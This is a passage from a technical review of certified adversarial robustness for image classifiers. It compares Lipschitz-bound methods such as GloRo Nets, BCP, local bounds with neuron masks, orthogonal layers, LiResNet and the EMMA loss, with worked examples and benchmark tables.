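Even an exact Lipschitz constant can leave robust inputs without a certificate. Leino's 2023 paper gives an example with two input coordinates, where one class scores 0 and the other scores max(x₁, x₂). A MaxMin network with two hidden units computes these scores with a norm product of 1, and the gap between them also has Lipschitz constant 1. The decision boundary consists of the negative halves of the two axes, which meet at a right angle at the origin.

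At ε = 1, the input (0.8, 0.8) has a margin of only 0.8, so it gets no certificate. The prediction is still robust, because the nearest boundary point is the corner, at a distance of 1.13. A local bound would not help, because the local constant is also 1.

Where the decision boundary has a corner, the inputs at distance ε from the boundary form an arc around it. The inputs that barely qualify for a certificate are those whose margin equals a fixed value. In a ReLU or MaxMin network they form flat pieces, so they cannot match the arc exactly. Leino proves that, for some decision boundaries that piecewise linear networks can produce, certification with Lipschitz constants therefore misses some robust inputs. With Lipschitz functions in general, it can find all of them, because every boundary has a function whose margin is proportional to the distance from it. This second result extends the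 2021 theorem from a finite set of points to all inputs.

The loss can be much larger in higher dimensions. Suppose d perpendicular flat pieces of the boundary meet at a corner and the margin is the largest of the d coordinates. No input is certified inside the cube of width ε that has one vertex at the corner and extends into the region where all coordinates are positive. But every input in the cube that is more than ε from the corner is robust. These inputs make up 21% of the cube in two dimensions and 99.75% in ten, where some are more than 3ε from the boundary.

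More hidden units let a network approximate the arc with many short pieces. Leino generated two classes of points, with every point at least ε from a boundary with such a corner, and trained MaxMin networks to certify them. Two hidden units can represent the boundary, but only a network with 200 units certified nearly all the points. The smaller networks tended to learn a blunter corner, so in practice the limitation may reduce accuracy as well as the number of points certified. Training also rounds corners only where this is needed to certify training images, so new images near other corners may go uncertified.

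Leino warns against extrapolating from this two-dimensional example, which does not show how often real images lie near sharp corners. He proposes smooth activation functions that also preserve the gradient's length. Randomised smoothing produces curved boundaries by averaging over noise, and he suggests this may be one reason for its higher certified accuracy.

### The measured slack

Leino and colleagues tested how loose the bounds were in practice by searching for pairs of inputs between which the difference in two class scores changes fastest. They started from 100 random pairs of test images and took 7,500 gradient steps from each. The steepest change they found is a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant. For the local constants, they ran a similar search inside the balls around 100 random test images and averaged the results.

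The table gives the results for the GloRo Nets with MaxMin.

| Dataset | Upper bound from the norms | Lower bound on the global constant | Lower as share of upper | Average lower bound on the local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 1.58 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the product of the weights' operator norms overestimates the global Lipschitz constant by a factor of at most 1.4, while the global constant appears to be about three times the average local one. On all three datasets, the gap between the local and global constants looks larger than this overestimate. The local constants are estimated by a search that can miss the steepest places, so their true values may be higher.

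The same caveat applies to the global constant. Leino and colleagues note that searching for a lower bound becomes harder with more input dimensions, so some of the apparent slack on Tiny-ImageNet may come from a poor lower bound. They also suggest that using fewer power iterations on the larger datasets made the upper bounds looser. This is consistent with their ReLU networks, but they list five iterations per step on every dataset for the MaxMin networks.

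The upper bound was much looser without GloRo training. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the upper bound on the global constant was 54,000, the lower bound was 140 and the average local estimate was 17.1. The upper bound was more than 3,000 times the local estimate, compared with about three times in the GloRo Net.

Leino and colleagues calculated that replacing the upper bound with the lower one would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. The resulting certificates would not be valid, but 64% is roughly the most that an exact global constant could achieve for this network. PGD accuracy was 69.2%, about five points higher. Local bounds might recover some of those points. Others may come from images near corners or images on which a stronger attack would succeed.

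Training on a global bound can reduce accuracy even when the bound is tight. The ReLU version of the MNIST network had an upper bound of 3.2 and a lower bound of 3.0, so the lower bound was 94% of the upper, a higher share than with MaxMin. Yet its clean accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 97.0% for MaxMin, and its certified accuracy was almost 11 points lower. Training on the bound favours functions for which the bound is tight. If ReLU networks can represent fewer of these, the restriction lowers accuracy but hardly affects the measured slack.

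### How much of the lead came from MaxMin

The GloRo Nets that beat convex relaxation and BCP used MaxMin, while both baselines used ReLU. Leino and colleagues state that GloRo Nets match or outperform the baselines even with ReLU, but their results, given here as certified accuracy in per cent, only partly support this.

| Dataset and ε | Convex relaxation | BCP | ReLU GloRo Net, cross-entropy | ReLU GloRo Net, two-term loss | MaxMin GloRo Net |
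|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.0 | 84.7 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 95.7 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 49.3 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | – | 20.1 | 13.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |

The claim holds on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the better ReLU network comes within 0.3 points of BCP, a reasonable match, but on Tiny-ImageNet it is 4.5 points behind.

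The comparison in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is less favourable to GloRo. It lists the ReLU GloRo Net at 49.3% on CIFAR-10, against 51.3% for BCP, and at 13.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, against 20.0%. These GloRo figures match those for networks trained with plain cross-entropy, although the two-term loss had given better results on both datasets. With those fairer figures, GloRo still trails BCP, but by 0.3 points instead of 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and by 4.5 instead of about 7 on Tiny-ImageNet.

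On MNIST at the larger radius, the GloRo Net led BCP by 4.0 points with ReLU and by 14.9 with MaxMin, so nearly three quarters of the 14.9-point lead came with the change of activation. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the GloRo Net had no lead without MaxMin. These differences don't isolate the activation's effect, because Leino and colleagues also changed other settings. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ReLU network had different data augmentation, a slightly larger training radius and smaller batches.

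MaxMin also raised the certified accuracy of Huang and colleagues' local-bound method from 54.3% to 60.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.7% to 23.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. With MaxMin in both networks, the local-bound method was ahead of the GloRo Net by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet.

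## Local bounds that leave out neurons that cannot change

Many neurons in a ReLU network have constant output near a given image. These neurons cannot pass on a perturbation, so a bound that only has to hold near that image can leave out their incoming and outgoing weights. Huang and colleagues based their training method on this observation.

At every training step, the method has to find out which neurons can change for each image. Exact local Lipschitz constants are NP-hard to compute, and good approximations, such as those from semidefinite programming, take too long to run inside a training loop. Huang and colleagues instead used the quick estimates from BCP, one of the baselines that Leino and colleagues had compared with GloRo Nets.

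### A range for every neuron

Box propagation, also called interval bound propagation, gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit. It treats the possible inputs to a layer as a box with midpoint m and a vector r of half-widths. After the layer Wx + b, the midpoint is Wm + b and the half-widths are |W|·r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces negative limits with zero. These limits are valid but often loose, because a box allows every coordinate to take its worst value at once.

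The operator norms give a second set of limits. After k layers, a perturbation of length ε has length at most ρ = ε·‖W₁‖·…·‖W_k‖, so the input of a neuron with weight vector w in the next layer can move by at most ‖w‖·ρ.

Lee, Lee and Park (2020) introduced BCP, short for box constraint propagation, in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*. It computes both sets of limits and keeps the smaller upper limit and the larger lower limit for each neuron. (The formula in their paper has the two the wrong way round, but Huang and colleagues print it correctly.)

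Suppose the first layer is the example matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the input is (1, −1) and ε is 0.1. The two neurons receive 3 and −1. These values can change by up to 0.3 and 0.9 within the box, and by up to 0.30 and 0.64 within the ball. Within the ball, they therefore range from 2.7 to 3.3 and from −1.64 to −0.36. The second neuron's value is always negative there, so its ReLU outputs zero.

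If a neuron in the next layer adds the two outputs, the box allows it to move by 0.3, because the second output is fixed. The ball has grown to a radius of 0.67 and allows a movement of 0.95. In the first layer the ball never gives looser limits than the box, but deeper in the network the box can be much tighter.

At the last hidden layer, the possible values lie inside both the ball and the box. For each wrong class, BCP finds the point in this intersection where the true class's lead is smallest:

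1. Start at the worst point of the ball, ignoring the box.
2. Move every coordinate that lies outside the box to the nearest value inside it.
3. Stretch the other coordinates until the point is back on the surface of the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no coordinate lies outside the box.

If the lead depends on two neurons with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and the ball has radius 1, the lead can fall by at most 1.0. The worst point, measured from the ball's centre, is (−0.6, −0.8). If the box lets the second neuron change by only 0.5, the worst point moves to (−0.87, −0.5) and the lead can fall by at most 0.92. Lee and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the exact minimum in fewer rounds than there are coordinates.

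BCP's loss is a weighted average of the cross-entropy on the ordinary scores and on the resulting worst-case logits, with more weight moving to the worst-case logits as training proceeds. On the trained networks, adding the box reduced the average shift between scores and worst-case logits by 55% on MNIST, 46% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, Lipschitz-Margin Training and training with boxes alone both produced constant functions, while BCP certified 20.1%.

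However, the radius of the ball still comes from the full norm of every layer. In the small example, BCP has already shown that the second neuron is off, but the ball grows as if it were on.

### Deleting rows and columns

Huang and colleagues use BCP's ranges to shrink the weight matrices themselves. Let I_k be a diagonal matrix, called a mask, with a 1 for each neuron in layer k that can vary within the ball and a 0 for each that cannot. With ordinary ReLU, a neuron cannot vary if its upper limit is zero or less. Multiplying a weight matrix by a mask on the left removes the rows that feed constant neurons. Multiplying on the right removes the columns that read from them. The local bound at the image x is the product of the reduced norms,

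L(x) ≤ ‖W_K·I_{K−1}‖ · ‖I_{K−1}·W_{K−1}·I_{K−2}‖ · … · ‖I₁·W₁‖.

The bound remains valid without the deleted rows and columns. For any two points in the ball, the hidden vectors after each activation agree at every constant neuron, so their difference is zero there. The deleted columns would only multiply these zeros, and the deleted rows would only feed neurons whose outputs do not change. Each reduced matrix therefore stretches the difference by at most a factor of its norm.

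The product also never exceeds the ordinary norm product. Deleting a row of W removes an entry from Wv, which cannot make Wv longer. Deleting a column leaves fewer possible vectors v, so the largest stretch cannot rise. Huang and colleagues prove this through eigenvalues. Adding a row z to a matrix A turns AᵀA into AᵀA + zᵀz, which cannot lower the largest eigenvalue.

In the small example, deleting the second row of the first matrix lowers its norm from 6.71 to 3. Deleting the second column of the next layer's weight matrix, (1, 1), lowers its norm from 1.41 to 1. The bound falls from 9.5 to 3, which is the exact local constant.

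How much deleting a row lowers the norm depends on the row. If the first neuron had been constant instead of the second, the remaining row (4, 5) would still have norm 6.40. Deleting many rows can leave a matrix's norm almost unchanged if those rows contribute little in the direction the matrix stretches most.

The masks are valid only within distance ε, so the bound is too. If the margin divided by √2·L(x) is 0.3 but the masks assume ε = 0.14, the certificate covers only a radius of 0.14. Certifying a larger radius requires new masks, and more neurons can vary in a larger ball.

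### Activations with a ceiling

An ordinary ReLU has only one flat part, below zero. Huang and colleagues add a second by giving each neuron a ceiling θ, learned along with the weights. The output is zero for inputs below zero, equal to the input between zero and θ, and θ for anything higher. An earlier activation, ReLU6, has a fixed ceiling of 6. With the learned ceiling, a neuron is constant if the upper limit on its input is at most zero or the lower limit is at least θ.

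Their worked example shows how much this can matter. The network has three inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The first two weight matrices each multiply the three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, the last layer adds the three values, and every ceiling is 1. The norms are 3, 3 and √3, so the global bound is 9√3, about 15.6.

Take the input (1, −1, 0) with ε = 0.1. The ranges after the first matrix are

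- 2.7 to 3.3 for the first neuron, which is above the ceiling, so its output is always 1;
- −2.2 to −1.8 for the second, whose output is always 0;
- −0.1 to 0.1 for the third, whose output varies between 0 and 0.1.

The second matrix turns these outputs into 3, 0 and a value between 0 and 0.1, so again only the third neuron varies. Each weight matrix reduces to a single entry of 1, and the local bound is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1, which is also the exact local constant. Without the ceilings, the first neuron would stay in the calculation in both layers and the bound would be 9√2, or about 12.7, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the ceilings.

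MaxMin has no flat part, so Huang and colleagues clip both of its outputs. The larger value of a pair cannot rise above a learned threshold a, and the smaller cannot fall below a learned threshold b. If a pair receives 5 and −2 with thresholds a = 4 and b = −1, it outputs 4 and −1, and small changes to the inputs do not change these outputs. When one output is constant, the bound can leave out the corresponding column of the next matrix. It must keep the pair's rows in the previous matrix unless both outputs are constant, because each output can depend on either input. MaxMin preserves the gradient's length, but clipping removes this property only at outputs that have reached a threshold.

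### The sparsity loss

A mask switches abruptly between 0 and 1, so the reduced norms give the optimiser no gradient for turning a varying neuron into a constant one. Huang and colleagues therefore add a sparsity loss. For a neuron with range ℓ to u and ceiling θ, it is proportional to

max(0, u) + λ_θ · max(0, θ − ℓ).

The first term falls as the neuron moves towards being always off, and the second falls as it moves towards being always at its ceiling, but no neuron can do both. With λ_θ = 1, the two terms add up to θ + (u − ℓ) for a varying neuron, so minimising them narrows its range and lowers its ceiling without favouring either state. Huang and colleagues got better results with λ_θ = 0.1, which mostly pushes neurons towards being off.

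On Tiny-ImageNet, a weight of 0.01 on the whole sparsity loss raised certified accuracy from 19.9% to 20.7%, while a weight of 0.1 lowered it to 19.8%. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments used a weight of zero, so the sparsity loss did not affect those results.

### Why neurons that are always on stay in

A ReLU whose input is positive throughout the ball passes that input on unchanged, so it is linear there. Treating it like a neuron that can switch may make the bound looser than necessary. If every neuron in a layer were on throughout the ball, one could multiply the weight matrices on either side of the layer and take the norm of the result, which may be far below the product of their norms.

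The difficulty is that most layers contain both kinds. For one hidden layer, splitting them gives the bound

‖W₂·D·W₁‖ + ‖W₂·V‖ · ‖V·W₁‖,

where D keeps the neurons that are always on and V those that can switch. Adding the two parts can cost more than merging the matrices saves. Suppose both weight matrices leave a vector of two entries unchanged, and one neuron is always on while the other can switch. Each part is then 1, so the bound is 2, although the norm product is only 1.

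Huang and colleagues show that a network with two hidden layers already has four such terms, and each further layer doubles the number. In their worked example without ceilings, the split would help: it gives 10, compared with 12.7 for the masks and a true local constant of about 9.1. But it carries no guarantee of improving on the norm product, so they left it out. (LipLT, the global bound of Fazlyab and colleagues, avoids the problem by splitting every ReLU in the same way.)

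### A training step

The method fits into any training algorithm that uses a Lipschitz bound for Euclidean distance. Huang and colleagues combined it with the losses of BCP and GloRo. One step goes as follows:

1. Compute a range for every neuron, separately for each image in the batch.
2. Set the masks, marking each neuron as varying or constant.
3. For every image and layer, load a starting vector and run a few passes of power iteration on the reduced matrix.
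4. Multiply the resulting norms to get a local bound for each image.
5. Compute the worst-case logits, or the score of ⊥, from that bound.
6. Update the weights and ceilings by the gradient of the loss, plus the sparsity loss if its weight is not zero.

In step 3, the program sets the entries at constant neurons to zero before and after each multiplication, which has the same effect as removing those neurons from the matrix. This also works for convolutions, where a neuron is one position in one channel. Each neuron corresponds to one row of the layer's matrix, but deleting the kernel weights behind that row would affect all the other positions, because they use the same weights.

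For CIFAR-10, they trained for 800 epochs with two passes of power iteration per step. They raised ε gradually to 0.155, slightly above the test radius of 0.141.

### Starting vectors for power iteration

One saved vector per layer is enough for a global bound, but with local bounds every image has its own masks and therefore its own most-stretched directions. Huang and colleagues compared saving a vector for every image and layer with starting from random vectors each time. The table gives accuracies in per cent for their ReLU network on CIFAR-10.

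| Starting vector | Passes per step | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7 | 69.0 | 0.5 |
| Random | 5 | 73.7 | 66.8 | 46.0 |
| Random | 10 | 72.0 | 65.8 | 51.6 |
| Saved from the previous epoch | 2 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |

The network in the first row has the highest clean and PGD accuracy but almost no certificates. Two passes of power iteration from a random start badly underestimate the norms, so the loss does little to stop them from growing. Running power iteration to convergence at test time reveals that the true norms are far too large. Starting from a saved vector avoids this because the passes accumulate over the epochs, even though the weights and masks change.

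Saving the vectors takes a lot of memory. The CIFAR-10 network needs about 114,000 numbers per image, which comes to about 11 GB for the 50,000 training images at 16-bit precision. Low precision does no harm because the vectors are only starting points. Huang and colleagues suggest compressing them further or training a small network to predict them.

### Gains in accuracy

The next table compares training with and without the masks, using figures from Huang and colleagues. All values are percentages, at ε = 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for the other two datasets.

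| Dataset, activation and loss | Clean, without masks | Clean, with masks | Certified, without masks | Certified, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, GloRo | 92.9 | 96.3 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| MNIST, ReLU, BCP | 92.4 | 93.0 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, GloRo | 70.7 | 76.4 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, BCP | 65.7 | 70.7 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-10, MaxMin, GloRo without masks, BCP with | 77.0 | 77.4 | 58.4 | 60.7 |
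| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU, GloRo | 31.3 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU, BCP | 28.7 | 30.8 | 20.0 | 20.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MaxMin, GloRo without masks, BCP with | 35.5 | 36.9 | 22.4 | 23.4 |

Clean accuracy rose in every row, by up to six points, and certified accuracy rose in every row but one. This fits the idea that a looser bound forces the network to be flatter than certification requires.

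The rows with the BCP loss and ReLU give the cleanest comparison. In the GloRo rows, the masked version also includes BCP's box constraint, which an ordinary GloRo Net lacks. In the MaxMin rows, the loss changes too. On CIFAR-10, a network with orthogonal convolutions had already reached 59.2%, so the masked MaxMin network beat the best earlier figure by 1.5 points. On MNIST, Huang and colleagues compare only ReLU networks, but Leino and colleagues had already published a MaxMin GloRo Net with a certified accuracy of 62.8%, seven points above the best masked network.

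Even the gain from 51.3% to 54.3% probably overstates the effect of the masks a little. The headline figures are the best of three runs, and the mean for this network was 53.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.60. On Tiny-ImageNet, the mean for the ReLU network was 20.5%, half a point above BCP. The paper gives no means for the MaxMin networks. The CIFAR-10 training also ran for four times as many epochs as BCP's, which may account for part of the gain.

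Applying the masks only after training helps much less than training with them. On a finished BCP network, the masks raised certified accuracy from 51.3% to 51.8%, and the average local bound was 11.08, 2% below the global bound of 11.35. On a network trained with the masks, the average local bound was 6.68, 15% below the global bound of 7.89. The global bound certified 51.0% of the test images on that network, about the same as BCP without the masks, and the local bound raised this to 54.3%.

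A reduction of 15% is small, given that the masks removed more than 45% of the rows and columns, and that Leino and colleagues estimated a factor of three between the global and local constants of their CIFAR-10 network. One likely reason is that training on norms evens out the largest singular values. If a matrix stretches many directions almost equally, a deletion that removes one leaves the others. The bound also treats every remaining neuron as if it could switch on and off independently.

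Training seems to affect which neurons become constant. The masked network had more varying neurons than the BCP network but a tighter local bound. Huang and colleagues conclude that the masked network learned to keep constant the neurons that contributed most to the bound and let others vary to help with classification.

### Computation

Each image needs its own power iteration in every layer, so training takes longer. The table gives seconds per epoch.

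| Dataset | Convex relaxation | GloRo | BCP | Masks with the BCP or GloRo loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 689 | 9.0 | 17.3 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369 | 6.5 | 26.0 | 69.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | – | – | 343.5 | 398.8 |

On CIFAR-10, an epoch takes almost eleven times as long as with GloRo and 2.7 times as long as with BCP. At 69.8 seconds each, 800 epochs take 15.5 hours. The extra time on Tiny-ImageNet is only 16%, partly because the ReLU network there used one pass of power iteration per step. The comparison with convex relaxation overstates the newer methods' speed advantage, because the convex relaxation times are identical to those Lee and colleagues measured on an older graphics card.

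Certification also takes longer, since the norms have to converge for each image. In the second-to-last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, power iteration took 137 passes on average before the vector changed by no more than 0.001. The averages for the convolutional layers were between 355 and 928.

Most test images do not need this calculation. On the CIFAR-10 network, the global bound certifies 51.0%, and PGD finds an error for another 35.2%, including images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The remaining 13.8% require a local bound, which succeeds for about a quarter of them. For a slightly smaller CIFAR-10 network, checking the whole test set took 7 minutes. Huang and colleagues also tried a strong general-purpose verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, on a network of the same layout that they trained to be easy to verify. The verifier took about 150 GPU hours and certified 51.1%, compared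 with 53.5% for their own method.

The converged norms are still approximations from below. Replacing them with the proven upper bounds that Murray recommends would take far longer than for a global bound, because the calculation would have to run for every image. It took 19.5 seconds for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, so at that rate the 1,380 test images that need a local bound would take about seven and a half hours.

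### Later work on local bounds

Most later methods compute tighter local bounds for networks that are already trained. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the network's matrix of derivatives over the whole ball. Each ReLU contributes a slope of 0 if it is always off, 1 if it is always on, and between 0 and 1 if it can switch. The method follows these slopes through the layers with linear upper and lower limits, so it keeps information about signs and cancellations that a product of norms discards. Given more time, it can split the range of a neuron that switches into two cases and bound each separately. It measures perturbations by the largest change to any input value, and the paper does not cover training.

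*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) uses semidefinite programming and adds a test that can show that its bound is exact. To keep the problem manageable, it replaces the network with a smaller one that computes the same outputs near the chosen input, much as the masks do. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) derives its bounds from the range of slopes that each neuron can have near the input. Its mean certified radius was 6.14 times the one from a trivial bound. Such a large improvement on an already trained network suggests that much of the slack comes from leaving out information that masks cannot use.

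A closer successor, *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025), changes the network to make its local bound tighter. Han and Kim start from an adversarially trained network and look for ReLUs that can switch within the ball and strongly influence the next layer. They score each neuron by the width of its range times the largest weight applied to its output. They then replace the chosen ReLUs with straight lines with learned slopes and offsets, and continue adversarial training. A straight line needs no relaxation, so the computed bounds become tighter. The replaced neurons are linear for all images, whereas Huang and colleagues make neurons constant for particular images. Han and Kim also limit perturbations by the largest change to any pixel value, so their results are not comparable with certificates for Euclidean distance.

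Han and Kim claim to prove that replacing all the switching ReLUs in a layer with lines of slope at most 1 never raises the true local constant. This is false in general. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has constant 1, but replacing both ReLUs with lines of slope 1 gives 2x, which has constant 2. Their experiments, in which the local constants fell, support the method better than this lemma does.

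For Euclidean perturbations, better global bounds soon gave higher certified accuracy than the masks. Fazlyab and colleagues argue that local bounds are less computationally efficient and may have no advantage over other local methods of similar complexity. Their ReLU network, trained with LipLT, reached 64.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten points more than Huang and colleagues' ReLU network and 3.5 points more than their MaxMin network.

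Masks also work poorly with networks composed of 1-Lipschitz layers, by far the most common design today according to Brau and colleagues. Many of these layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Deleting fewer than half the rows and fewer than half the columns of a square orthogonal matrix always leaves its norm at 1, because some nonzero vector supported on the remaining columns has an image supported on the remaining rows, and so keeps its full length. The local bound would therefore equal the global one even if 45% of the neurons were constant, as in the networks of Huang and colleagues.

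The 60.7% from 2021 is no longer a leading result. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists 64.8% at the same radius for an earlier network of 1-Lipschitz layers, and a higher figure for its own network. The earlier network has 236 million parameters, about a hundred times as many as the CIFAR-10 networks in this comparison, so the bound does not explain the whole difference.

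## Layers fixed at norm one and the move to ImageNet

Minimising the norm product conflicts with the classification loss, which can be lowered by making the scores steeper. Most certifiably robust networks avoid this conflict by using layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any parameter values. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is then also at most 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. An image therefore needs a margin of about 0.2 to be certified at ε = 36/255.

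Training such a network only has to enlarge the margins, because the shift in the worst-case logits is the constant √2·ε and no gradient passes through the norms. However, plain cross-entropy changes little across margins this small. With two classes, it falls only from 0.69 at a margin of zero to 0.60 at a margin of 0.2. Brau and colleagues describe the common remedy of dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.05, a margin of 0.2 becomes 4.0 and the cross-entropy falls to 0.02. At higher temperatures, the loss keeps falling appreciably as margins grow beyond 0.2, which gives more certificates at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

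Most designs use orthogonal matrices, because a matrix of norm 1 that shortens some vectors can also reduce the margin.

### Turning any matrix into an orthogonal one

The Cayley transform produces an orthogonal matrix W from an unconstrained square matrix θ:

1. Compute A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A.
2. Compute W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Multiplying a vector v by a skew-symmetric matrix A gives a vector at right angles to v. By Pythagoras, v + Av and v − Av have the same length. W maps the first to the second, so it preserves length. This holds for every input, because I + A never shrinks a vector and is therefore invertible, so any vector can be written as v + Av.

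If θ is the example matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then A has rows (0, −4) and (4, 0), and W has rows (−15/17, 8/17) and (−8/17, −15/17). The norm of θ is 6.71, but W is a rotation by 152 degrees, so both its singular values are 1. The optimiser changes θ freely, with gradients passing through the formula. After training, the program computes W once and stores it, so a prediction takes no longer than with an ordinary layer.

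The exponential of A is also orthogonal. It is the series

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

which for the example gives a rotation by 4 radians. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix that exactly reverses some direction. The exponential can, for instance with a half turn.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. The Fourier transform splits a wrap-around convolution into one small matrix per spatial frequency, and the Cayley transform can make each of these orthogonal. But the resulting kernel is as large as the image, so the layer has to run in the frequency domain, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse for every prediction.

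Other constructions differ mainly in how they deal with this:

- SOC (skew orthogonal convolutions) applies the exponential series to a convolution and cuts it off after a few terms. It recomputes the series for each input, so the extra work continues after training.
- AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) divides each column of θ by a number large enough to guarantee a norm of at most 1. For the example matrix this number is 6.71 for both columns, which leaves singular values of 1 and 0.33.
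- SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layers) builds an activation and a skip connection into one layer that has constant at most 1 as a whole.
- BRO (block reflector orthogonal layers) reverses the directions spanned by the columns of a tall matrix θ and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. For convolutions it also works in the frequency domain.

AOL and SLL layers need not start out orthogonal, but *LipNeXt* reports that training brings them close to it.

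### Optimising over orthogonal matrices

All these layers evaluate their formula, and differentiate through it, at every training step. Manifold optimisation instead trains W itself. It starts from an orthogonal matrix and takes only steps that keep it orthogonal. (The orthogonal matrices form a smooth curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices.)

An ordinary gradient step leaves this surface. If W is the identity and a step adds the matrix with rows (0, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0), both singular values rise to 1.005. A hundred similar steps could raise the norm to 1.64. A step on the manifold goes as follows:

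1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W.
2. Compute A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2. This keeps the part of the gradient that rotates W and discards the part that would stretch it.
3. Replace W by W·exp(−η·A), where η is the learning rate.

Since A is skew-symmetric, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. In the example, the step becomes a rotation by 0.1 radians and the norm stays at 1.

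Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would take too long for large layers. *LipNeXt* uses only a few terms of the series, which is enough because large networks need small learning rates, making η·A small. For the smallest steps, the program stops after the squared term. This makes a singular value too large by at most about two parts in ten million per step, but the errors add up, so at the end of every epoch the program computes a singular value decomposition and sets all singular values back to 1. Leaving this out lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%. The certificates also depend on the last of these corrections, because they assume that the norms are exactly 1.

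Brau and colleagues know of no such update rule for convolutional kernels, so a network trained this way must combine neighbouring pixels some other way.

### Linear residual blocks

Networks with fixed norms did not at first scale to larger images. Orthogonal convolutions are hard to fit into memory at 224×224 pixels, the usual image size for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) therefore kept the norms in the loss, as in GloRo Nets, and investigated why deeper networks had not certified more images.

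Skip connections were one obstacle. A conventional residual block computes x + g(x), where g contains two or three layers with activations between them. Its Lipschitz bound, 1 plus the bound on g, is usually too large because the two paths rarely change the output in the same direction in a high-dimensional space. These overestimates multiply across a deep network.

The LiResNet network uses blocks of the form x + Conv(x), with the activation after the sum. Each block is itself a convolution, whose kernel is the original one with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration on this combined kernel finds the norm of the whole block. For a convolution that multiplies its input by −0.5, this gives the exact value of 0.5, whereas adding the norms of the two branches gives 1.5. An ordinary convolution can represent the same functions as the block, but the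 skip connection helps gradients reach the early layers.

With 6, 12 and 18 linear blocks, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.5%, 66.3% and 66.6%. Networks with conventional residual blocks stayed at about 60% at every depth. Plain convolutional networks fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12, and failed to train with 18. All of these networks used the same loss, so the difference comes from the block. Accuracy with linear blocks stopped improving at around 30 blocks, where it reached 66.9%.

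### A loss that adapts its radius

The other obstacle was the number of classes. The GloRo output ⊥ depends only on the rival class closest to overtaking the predicted class. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the second-highest class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Widening the margin over one rival could leave another as the closest, and training then had to repeat part of the work.

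Hu, Zou and colleagues replaced this loss with one they call EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), which shifts the scores of all wrong classes. Let gᵢ be the gap between the true class and class i, and Kᵢ a bound on how fast that gap can change. The loss is

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(εᵢ·Kᵢ − gᵢ)), with εᵢ = gᵢ/Kᵢ, limited to the range from 0 to ε.

Lipschitz-Margin Training has almost the same form but uses the full ε for every class. In EMMA, εᵢ is the radius already certified against class i. If class i currently scores higher than the true class, εᵢ is zero and the network first learns to classify the image. If the certified radius is positive but below ε, the shift raises class i's score to equal the true class's. Once the radius reaches ε, the shift stops growing.

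In the example with scores (3.0, 1.0, 0.5), L = 4 and ε = 0.4, the second class has a certified radius of only 0.354, so EMMA raises its score by 2.0, to 3.0. The third class is already certified at ε, so it receives the full shift and rises to 2.76. The gradient computation treats εᵢ as a constant. For a correctly classified image, no shift exceeds the gap between that class's score and the top score, so shrinking the last layer's weights no longer lowers the loss. This removes an incentive that could push Lipschitz-Margin Training towards a constant function.

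In LiResNet, EMMA's gain in certified accuracy over the two-term GloRo loss was small with few classes: 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and more than a point on Tiny-ImageNet. EMMA lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on Tiny-ImageNet.

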